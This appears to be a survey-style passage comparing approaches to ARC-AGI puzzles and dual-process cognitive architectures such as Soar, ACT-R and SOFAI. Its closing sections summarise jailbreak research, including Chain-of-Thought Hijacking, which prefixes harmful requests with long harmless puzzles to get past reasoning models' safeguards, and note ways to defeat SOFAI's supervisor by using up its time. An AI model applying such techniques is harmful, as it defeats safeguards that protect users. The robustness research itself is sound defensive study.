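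Sapient trained HRM on the examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 public puzzles of the main test but not their test answers. HRM scored 41% on that test. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tried HRM on puzzles that had never been online. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, at $1.68 per puzzle. The 32% was impressive for such a small network, and the drop from 41% was too small to suggest that HRM had simply overfitted the public puzzles.

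### Which parts of the model mattered

ARC Prize also changed one part of HRM at a time to find out where the score came from.

| Change | Effect on accuracy, public puzzles |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of equal size instead of the two modules | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Two bursts instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Eight bursts instead of one | Doubles |
| Always 16 bursts, with no learned stopping | Falls by a few points at most |
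| No training on the other 560 puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| 30 altered versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Falls by about 4 points |

A transformer is the standard network design behind language models. Nobody tuned the replacement transformer, and HRM used more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters, so even the remaining 5-point difference may not come from the hierarchy. Repeated refinement mattered far more, mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 bursts of refinement but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

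The loop closely resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier network that also refines its output repeatedly and learns when to stop. The neuroscience therefore added little that engineers did not already have, although an advocate of brain-inspired AI could argue that repeated refinement is brain-like because the brain has many feedback connections.

The claim about small data also needs qualifying, because HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training data, so each new puzzle requires more training. ARC Prize compares this to CompressARC, a system by Liao and Gu that trains a fresh network on each puzzle's own examples and solves about 21% of the public puzzles. Training on each puzzle still counts as learning from few examples, because the correct outputs come only from a handful of pairs, but it is much slower than a person picking up a rule. HRM also doesn't produce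 a readable rule, because it stores the transformation in its weights and outputs only grids.

### One network with two layers

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, removed most of the biological inspiration. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps two states, the current answer y and a working memory z, which are simpler to interpret than fast and slow thinking. TRM updates z several times using the puzzle, y and the previous z, and then uses z to improve y. It repeats this process up to 16 times.

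TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than HRM with about a quarter of its parameters. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests on very hard Sudoku puzzles, adding more levels, with states at several scales, reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 77.6%.

These models need more computation than their small parameter counts suggest. TRM stores few weights but reuses them many times, so it still does a lot of arithmetic, and voting over altered grids multiplies that amount. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that sharing weights mainly reduces the number of parameters, not the length of the computation.

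Even the refinement loop may be unnecessary. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch to write out each output grid after its input, one cell at a time. Training took an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. The model scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM. Like HRM, it learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle and trains on the test puzzles' examples. That shared procedure seems to explain all three models' scores better than any resemblance to the brain.

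### Programs checked against the examples

A second approach is to find an explicit program. For the mirror puzzle, a language model might write one Python function that reverses each row and another that rotates the grid 180 degrees. A computer runs both on the examples and discards the second because it gets example 2 wrong. The first function solves the puzzle, and its code shows how it produces the answer.

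The check makes it worthwhile to try many times. If a language model writes a correct program with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts is correct with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.01, 500 attempts have a probability of about 0.99 of producing at least one correct program, even though 99% of the programs are wrong. But a program can pass the check and still be wrong. If the mirror puzzle had only its first example, the half-turn program would pass too. In the driving experiments, too, several interpretations of the concepts fitted all the training answers.

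In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% on the public leaderboard by having a language model write many programs. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes how Berman raised this to 53.6% with an evolutionary version, which builds new programs from the most promising ones. ARC Prize reports that SOAR, which trains an open language model on its own search attempts, solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1.

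ARC-AGI-2 showed how much this approach depends on the model that writes the programs. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* (Trelis) describes how two researchers spent about three months extending SOAR to these harder puzzles and scored 1.67%. They could still check each program exactly, but the language model hardly ever wrote a correct one.

Berman's next system, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, kept the evolutionary search but replaced Python with English. The language model Grok-4 writes instructions such as "reverse each row", and other copies of Grok-4 try to follow them on the examples. The system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, the best result at the time. English can express a vague rule more easily than code can, but a neural network now carries out the instructions and may make mistakes. The only exact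 symbolic step left is comparing its grid with the correct one.

At the opposite extreme, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, which uses no neural network and instead searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's live leaderboard. NVARC had won with 24.03%, but on a different set of hidden puzzles, so the difference is only a rough measure of what AlexNot added.

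### Large reasoning models

An ARC-AGI puzzle can also serve as a prompt for a general language model. This few-shot prompting became well known in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 learned many tasks from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In 2022, researchers at Google found that large models did much better if the examples showed intermediate steps. Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to produce such steps by themselves, often at great length, before answering.

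In December 2024, two weeks after Berman's first record, OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $200 per puzzle. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq built a system that makes an existing model revise its answers repeatedly, and it scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle.

The table compares the main results from each approach. The figures for TRM and Vakde's transformer are for public puzzles. HRM scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

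| System | Approach | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Small recurrent network | 32% | 2% | $1.48 and $1.68 |
| TRM | Smaller recurrent network | 45% | 8% | – |
| Vakde's transformer | Small ordinary network | 44% | 7% | Under 1 cent |
| Berman's second system | Written instructions, checked on examples | 79.6% | 29.4% | $8.42 on ARC-AGI-1 |
| o3-preview, 2024 | Reasoning model | 75.7% | – | $200 |
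| Poetiq, 2025 | Reasoning model with added refinement | – | 54% | $30 |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Reasoning model | 98.5% | 95.8% | – |

On ARC Prize's list of model results up to 20 November 2026, GPT-6.2 has the highest ARC-AGI-2 score and shares first place on ARC-AGI-1 with several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The list does not give costs. The annual ARC Prize contest requires systems to run offline, so they cannot call a company's model over the internet. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

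### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and the goal of a game by playing it. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

That result depends on the software around the model, called a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and its best score was 62.7%, at a total cost of $26,098. The other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and shortens long histories. With it, the score rose to 99.9% and the cost fell to $18,817. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 later reached 100% in the second harness and 70.3% in the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

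ARC-AGI-3 also measures how much experience a player needs. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The comparison group came from about 500 members of the public and included only those who finished the level. This is good evidence that the model learns quickly within a game, although it had trained on far more text and code than any person could read.

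Astra's notes partly explain how it played. It recorded the rules as compact formulas and invented abbreviations for objects, positions and planned moves. In a third harness, which allowed it to run code, it wrote its own tools: a maze solver, a model of how the guards moved and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Other teams build similar tools into their systems. Tycho, listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, lets a language model plan with an executable model of the game that has already passed tests meant to prove it wrong. Tycho scored 100% on the public games for $2,986.

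### The argument from scale and the reply

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. ARC-AGI now looks like another example, and it is particularly awkward for his critics because Chollet designed it to resist systems that rely on stored knowledge. Hand-made operations and a brain-inspired hierarchy both ended far behind general models. Additions to those models raised scores, but the next generation often made them unnecessary. In July 2026, about seven months after Poetiq's 54%, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the same benchmark. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that an elaborate agent system had raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%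 on ARC-AGI-3. Less than two weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly as high in a harness that did little more than preserve its reasoning.

The reply is that scale won with the help of symbols. Running a program and comparing its output with the correct grid are symbolic operations, and they are exact, unlike a network's confidence. Developers also train reasoning models partly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, so symbolic checking helped to shape even a model that runs no code during the test. When Astra had a code interpreter, it built parsers, search algorithms and planners, much the same parts that neuro-symbolic researchers have long recommended.

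The two positions disagree less than they seem to. Sutton named search, along with learning, as a method that keeps improving with more computation, so having a model write and test thousands of programs fits his argument quite well. He objected to knowledge that people put in by hand. The evidence mostly supports that objection, since Astra invented its own notation and tools, and reached 99.9% without running any code. The reply is more convincing as a description of what such systems do than as advice that people should design their rules. Training two similar models, one with checkable problems and one without, would show how much the symbolic checks contribute, but it would be very expensive.

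There are two reasons not to read too much into the scores. First, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that laboratories now tune their systems to this kind of puzzle. Hidden test sets prevent a model from memorising answers, but not from practising on thousands of similar puzzles, and such practice is itself a way for people to supply knowledge. Second, the puzzles are unusually well suited to automatic checking, because every example comes with an exact answer against which a program can be tested. Recognising a rare bird from one photograph allows no comparable check.

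The argument from scale also concerns final performance rather than how little data a system can learn from. Large models solve a new puzzle from two or three examples only after enormous amounts of earlier training. Systems with almost no earlier training score much lower, but their scores have risen quickly. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026, more than four times TRM's score.

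## A fast solver, a slow solver and a supervisor

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model put a fast and a slow module inside one small network, and the split added little to its scores. Cognitive architectures divide the work on a larger scale, between memories, rules and complete problem-solvers. Soar and ACT-R are the best-known examples. SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI", is newer and follows Kahneman's division between fast and slow thinking most literally.

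### One decision in Soar and ACT-R

Allen Newell's research group at Carnegie Mellon University created Soar. As *Score* (2023) describes it, Soar holds the current situation in working memory and has three kinds of long-term memory: procedural memory for rules, semantic memory for facts and episodic memory for past events. Each decision cycle has five phases:

1. Input adds what the sensors report.
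2. In elaboration, every matching rule fires. The rules add conclusions and propose operators, which are possible next steps, until no more rules apply.
3. In the decision phase, Soar compares the proposed operators by stored preferences and selects one.
4. Application changes working memory as the operator specifies.
5. Output sends any commands to the outside world.

Suppose an agent has an empty 5-litre jug and an empty 3-litre jug and must measure out 1 litre. Its rules propose filling either jug, and it has no preference between them. Soar treats such a tie as an impasse and opens a substate, where the same decision cycle runs on the smaller problem of what to do next (*NL2GenSym*, 2025). There the agent tries both options and finds that it can fill the 3-litre jug, pour it into the 5-litre jug, refill it and top up the 5-litre jug, which leaves exactly 1 litre in the smaller jug. Soar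 can then compile the result into a new rule, a process called chunking (*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, 2026). The next time both jugs are empty and the goal is 1 litre, the new rule leads the agent to choose the 3-litre jug, and no impasse occurs.

ACT-R also matches rules against a working state, but this state consists of a few small buffers for the current goal, the latest retrieved memory, perception and movement. One rule fires per cycle and changes a buffer, requests a memory or starts an action. How easily a memory comes back depends on its activation, which in the standard form is

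A = ln( Σⱼ tⱼ^(−0.5) ),

where tⱼ is the time since each earlier use. Retrieval time is proportional to e^(−A). A fact used 1 second and 100 seconds ago therefore comes back about 11 times faster than one used only 100 seconds ago.

According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour and Soar for building general AI agents. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reports that ACT-R's designers also assign its buffers to brain regions and test its predictions against brain scans.

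Neither has separate fast and slow systems. In Soar, slow thinking happens in a substate, and chunking turns its result into a fast rule. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) argues more generally that fast and slow thinking are operating modes of one architecture.

### SOFAI's decision rule

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) proposed SOFAI, which has a fast solver that answers from past experience, a separate slow solver that reasons or searches, and a metacognitive module that supervises both. Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. The fast solver always answers first, and the slow one runs only if the supervisor calls it.

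Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, give the rule for an agent that crosses a grid one move at a time. The supervisor first computes

trust = min(fast solver's confidence, share of its past moves that broke no constraint).

It accepts the fast move if trust is above a risk-aversion setting between 0 and 1 and the path so far is going about as well as usual. Otherwise, it computes

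cost = expected time of the slow solver / time remaining.

If the cost is above 1, there is no time to reason and the fast move stands. If not, the supervisor calls the slow solver when

E_slow − E_fast ≥ cost − ρ,

where E is the expected reward from each solver and ρ is a correction learned from experience. A small random element occasionally overrides this comparison so that the system keeps exploring.

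Suppose the slow solver needs 200 of the remaining 500 milliseconds, and its expected advantage is 0.3 on a normalised scale. It would use 0.4 of the remaining time, which is more than the expected advantage, so with ρ = 0 the supervisor keeps the fast solver's move. To set ρ, the supervisor periodically rebuilds some recent paths using only the slow solver. If those paths turn out better and ρ rises to 0.15, the threshold for calling the slow solver drops from 0.4 to 0.25, and the supervisor now calls it.

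### Crossing a grid

The grid has forbidden cells and forbidden moves, and the agent does not know where they are or where the goal is. It loses 4 points for each move and 50 for each constraint it breaks, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten does not go where the agent intended. The fast solver looks up which move has led to the best rewards so far.

The slow solver is based on a psychological theory of how people deliberate. It gives every move two scores, one for avoiding penalties and one for reaching the goal quickly. It then switches attention between the scores at random, accumulating preferences until one move passes a threshold. Both scores come from earlier reinforcement learning on the grid, so its reasoning also relies heavily on experience.

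The table shows averages over 500 paths on each of 10 grids. In the last two rows, the fast solver makes a random move a quarter of the time, which keeps it from getting stuck in loops.

| Solver | Moves | Reward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow alone | 11.5 | −208 | 236 ms |
| Fast alone | 21.6 | −622 | 26 ms |
| SOFAI | 16.3 | −156 | 100 ms |
| Fast alone, partly random | 12.2 | −453 | 1 ms |
| SOFAI, partly random fast solver | 9.4 | −122 | 70 ms |

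In the first three rows, the fast solver was quicker than SOFAI and the slow solver found shorter paths, yet *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (2025), an overview by the SOFAI team, claims from those rows that SOFAI beats both solvers on every measure. SOFAI's better reward also disappeared in follow-up tests that Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues report in an appendix, though its saving in time held up much better. The slow solver alone had the better average reward in 59 of 60 combinations of fast solver, supervisor settings and number of forbidden moves. With a non-random fast solver, SOFAI broke fewer constraints, but its paths were about four times as long when four moves were forbidden.

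The supervisor responds sensibly to changes in risk aversion. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and reduced broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per path.

SOFAI also shifts from its slow solver to its fast one as its memory fills. In an earlier version, described in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), the fast solver made most of the moves after about 450 paths. The researchers reasonably compare this to how people acquire a skill, though the fast solver gains only a longer record of moves and rewards on the same grid.

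### Planning

In planning, the system must produce a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks one at a time into a required stack. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) used two kinds of fast solver. One retrieves the plan from the most similar problem in memory. The other, Plansformer, is a language model trained on example plans. The supervisor multiplies the fast solver's confidence by its past success and requires the result to be at least 0.6, so a confidence of 0.8 and a past success of 0.7 would fall short at 0.56. The supervisor also simulates a plan before accepting it.

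On 700 block-stacking problems, the slow planner Fast Downward solved 586 within the time limit and SOFAI solved 671. On 240 harder problems, which involve what several agents know about each other, the slow planner solved 149 and SOFAI solved up to 222. But a problem counted as solved if a plan achieved about half of its goals, which favours a system that may return partial plans. A control version that retrieved old plans at random solved 181 of the harder problems, so almost half of the gain did not require recognising a similar case.

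The 2025 overview used a stricter test that required plans to achieve every goal. It covered six kinds of problem, with 100 examples of each.

| Planner | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer (fast) | 70.8% | 68.0% | 2.2 s |
| Fast Downward (slow) | 76.2% | 76.2% | 17.1 s |
| LPG (slow) | 100% | 45.5% | 0.7 s |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 84.3% | 81.0% | 8.7 s |
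| SOFAI with LPG | 100% | 76.2% | 2.4 s |

Combining Plansformer with Fast Downward helped, because each solved problems that the other could not. LPG, the "slow" planner, solved every problem and was three times as fast as Plansformer, the "fast" one, so the labels are the wrong way round for that pair. Plansformer contributed shorter plans. This is a useful result, but it comes from combining two programs with different strengths, which engineers did long before anyone called them System 1 and System 2.

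*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) shows how much the benefit depends on the gap in speed between the two solvers. The fast solver is a neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and the supervisor accepts its path only if it reaches the goal and an exact check finds no collision. When the slow solver needed a lot of computation, the success rate went from 84.8% to 85.1% and average time fell by 13%, from 5.7 to 5.0 seconds. When it needed little, the success rate rose from 82.0% to 84.1%, but average time rose from 0.66 to 0.98 seconds. Nearly all the time savings came from open spaces. In mazes and long slaloms the network usually failed, so the system had to run both solvers.

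### Language models in both roles

In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used language models for both solvers. The fast one answers directly and the slow one is a reasoning model. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. The supervisor calculates the share of links whose ends differ in colour and sends the fast model a list of the links that fail. After up to 15 attempts, or if progress stalls, it calls the reasoning model.

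On networks of 25 points, the combination solved 42% of problems and the reasoning model alone solved 2%. On faulty computer programs, the combination repaired 70% in Python and 73% in C++, while the reasoning model alone repaired 37% and 40%. These gaps are hard to interpret because only the fast model got feedback and repeated attempts. For the programs, the feedback included the input and correct output of a failed test. Giving the reasoning model the same feedback would show whether the division between fast and slow matters. Without that comparison, the experiment mostly shows the value of an exact checker, as the ARC-AGI program searches did. Both models were small, with about 8 billion parameters.

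When the reasoning model was given the fast model's failed attempts, it did worse at colouring but better at repairing programs. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a faulty program needs only a local correction, whereas one wrong colour may require changing the whole solution.

### Which decisions come with reasons

Mumuni and Mumuni note that a hybrid architecture can explain only the decisions made by its reasoning module. Their example is a gesture-recognition robot that alternates between a learned and a rule-based system. In SOFAI, fewer decisions therefore come with reasons as the fast solver gains skill. Even at the highest risk aversion, the fast solver made about two-thirds of the moves on the grid.

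How much this matters depends on the fast solver. If it retrieves an old plan, users can at least trace that plan to the problem it came from. Plansformer's plans cannot be traced this way, but a step-by-step simulation can show that they work. For many uses, such a simulation is a better reason to trust a plan than an explanation of how the planner found it.

ACT-R shows that experience can be readable. Mumuni and Mumuni describe work by Cranford and colleagues, who used it to model how people decide whether to carry out a cyberattack in an experimental task. The model predicts the payoff of an option by averaging remembered outcomes, weighted by activation:

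V = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ, where pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Aⱼ).

Here vᵢ is the outcome of case i, and Aᵢ is the case's activation, which is higher the more closely the case matches the current situation. In an invented example, a player remembers gaining 4 points from a target with a 20% chance of being monitored and losing 5 points on one with a 60% chance. A new target with a 40% chance matches both cases equally well, so they get equal weight and V is −0.5. If the new target's chance is 50% instead, and each percentage point of mismatch lowers activation by 0.05, the remembered loss gets 73% of the weight and V drops to −2.6.

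The weights show which cases drove the decision. The slope of V with respect to a feature, which Cranford and colleagues call cognitive salience, shows how much that feature mattered. Heatmaps for neural networks use the same kind of calculation, but here the features and cases have names. The calculation explains a model of a person, so how well it explains the actual person depends on how well the model fits.

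### Learning from few examples

Mumuni and Mumuni say that zero-shot and few-shot learning are "not specifically implemented" in cognitive architectures, but are implicit in the aim of building autonomous agents. The measurements are consistent with this. SOFAI's planner does not rely on its fast solver until it has solved 20 problems of the same kind. In the grid experiments without added randomness, the shift to fast thinking took between 150 and 450 paths.

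Yan and colleagues report the clearest learning curve. They trained their network on the slow solver's successes on 100 problems of each kind, then let it learn from the slow solver's corrections on 500 more. Its success rate on new problems rose from 36.3% to 49.5% when the slow solver was the one that uses less computation and makes short local corrections. The rate rose only from 25.8% to 30.3% with the more computationally demanding solver, whose long detours were harder to imitate. Soar's chunking is closer to one-shot learning because it forms a rule from a single solved impasse, but someone must first write the rules that solve the impasse.

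### Several senses and a deliberate attacker

The survey's main argument for robustness is that an architecture can check one sense against another. If a robot's camera seems to show two cars colliding, there should also be a loud noise, and the robot can require both before it reports a crash. An attacker then has to fool both the camera and the microphone to fake a crash, but only one of them to hide a real one. Accepting either signal alone would make crashes easier to fake and harder to hide, so the check moves the weakness unless the robot treats any disagreement between the sensors as a warning. The survey also mentions that sensors can interfere with one another.

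It is unknown whether this works against an attacker. None of the SOFAI experiments included one, and there seems to be no published adaptive attack on Soar or ACT-R as complete systems. Few architectures have the three as stated goals, so Mumuni and Mumuni had to infer some of their ratings. The same expectation appears in newer proposals. For example, in *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025) attribute people's resistance to distorted images to feedback in the brain and expect a brain-like design to have the same resistance.

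SOFAI's supervisor accepts answers from a fast solver that is confident and has a good record, so an attack that leaves the solver confident in a wrong answer could get past it. An exact check prevents this, provided that the map or problem description it uses is accurate. The time limit is another weakness. On the grid, the supervisor accepts the fast move when too little time remains, and Yan and colleagues' system falls back on its best fast path if the slow solver fails. An attacker who can make problems harder or use up time could therefore get the system to accept an answer that the supervisor would normally reject.

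### Longer reasoning as a defence

The best evidence that slow thinking helps against attacks comes from models without a separate fast solver, slow solver and supervisor. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, published in January 2025 by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, tested the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini by letting them reason for longer, without training them on the attacks. The share of successful attacks usually fell as reasoning grew longer, often to nearly zero, on tasks such as arithmetic with misleading instructions in the prompt and reading web pages with hidden commands.

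More reasoning did not reliably help, however, when a request was harmful under one interpretation of the rules and acceptable under another, probably because such requests had no definite answer. The researchers also found prompts that attacked the reasoning itself, either by making a model think less or by drawing it into long, unproductive thought.

Later tests in 2025 found larger gaps. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, by Wu and colleagues, confirmed that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust, but showed that this depends on hiding the reasoning. When attackers could exploit the intermediate steps, robustness fell as reasoning grew, because a longer chain gave them more places to attack. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, by Zhao and colleagues, put long harmless puzzles in front of harmful requests and got past the safeguards of four commercial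 reasoning models at least 94% of the time.

These results support part of the dual-process idea. Extra computation before an answer can improve robustness when there is a clear standard to reason towards. But one network can do both the fast and the slow thinking, so the results don't support the claim that they need separate solvers.

The case for a separate supervisor is stronger. In a reasoning model, the attacker's text enters the same process that decides how long to think and when to refuse, and the hijacking attack exploits this. The 2025 SOFAI overview argues for keeping that control outside the solvers, though mainly because language models are hard to govern. A plan simulator does not process persuasive text, and rule-based filters such as R²-Guard also sit outside the model, though they rely on learned detectors. Few harmful requests can be checked as exactly as a collision can.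 An informative experiment would compare one reasoning model with and without an outside supervisor, using the same computing budget and letting the attacker adapt to each setup.
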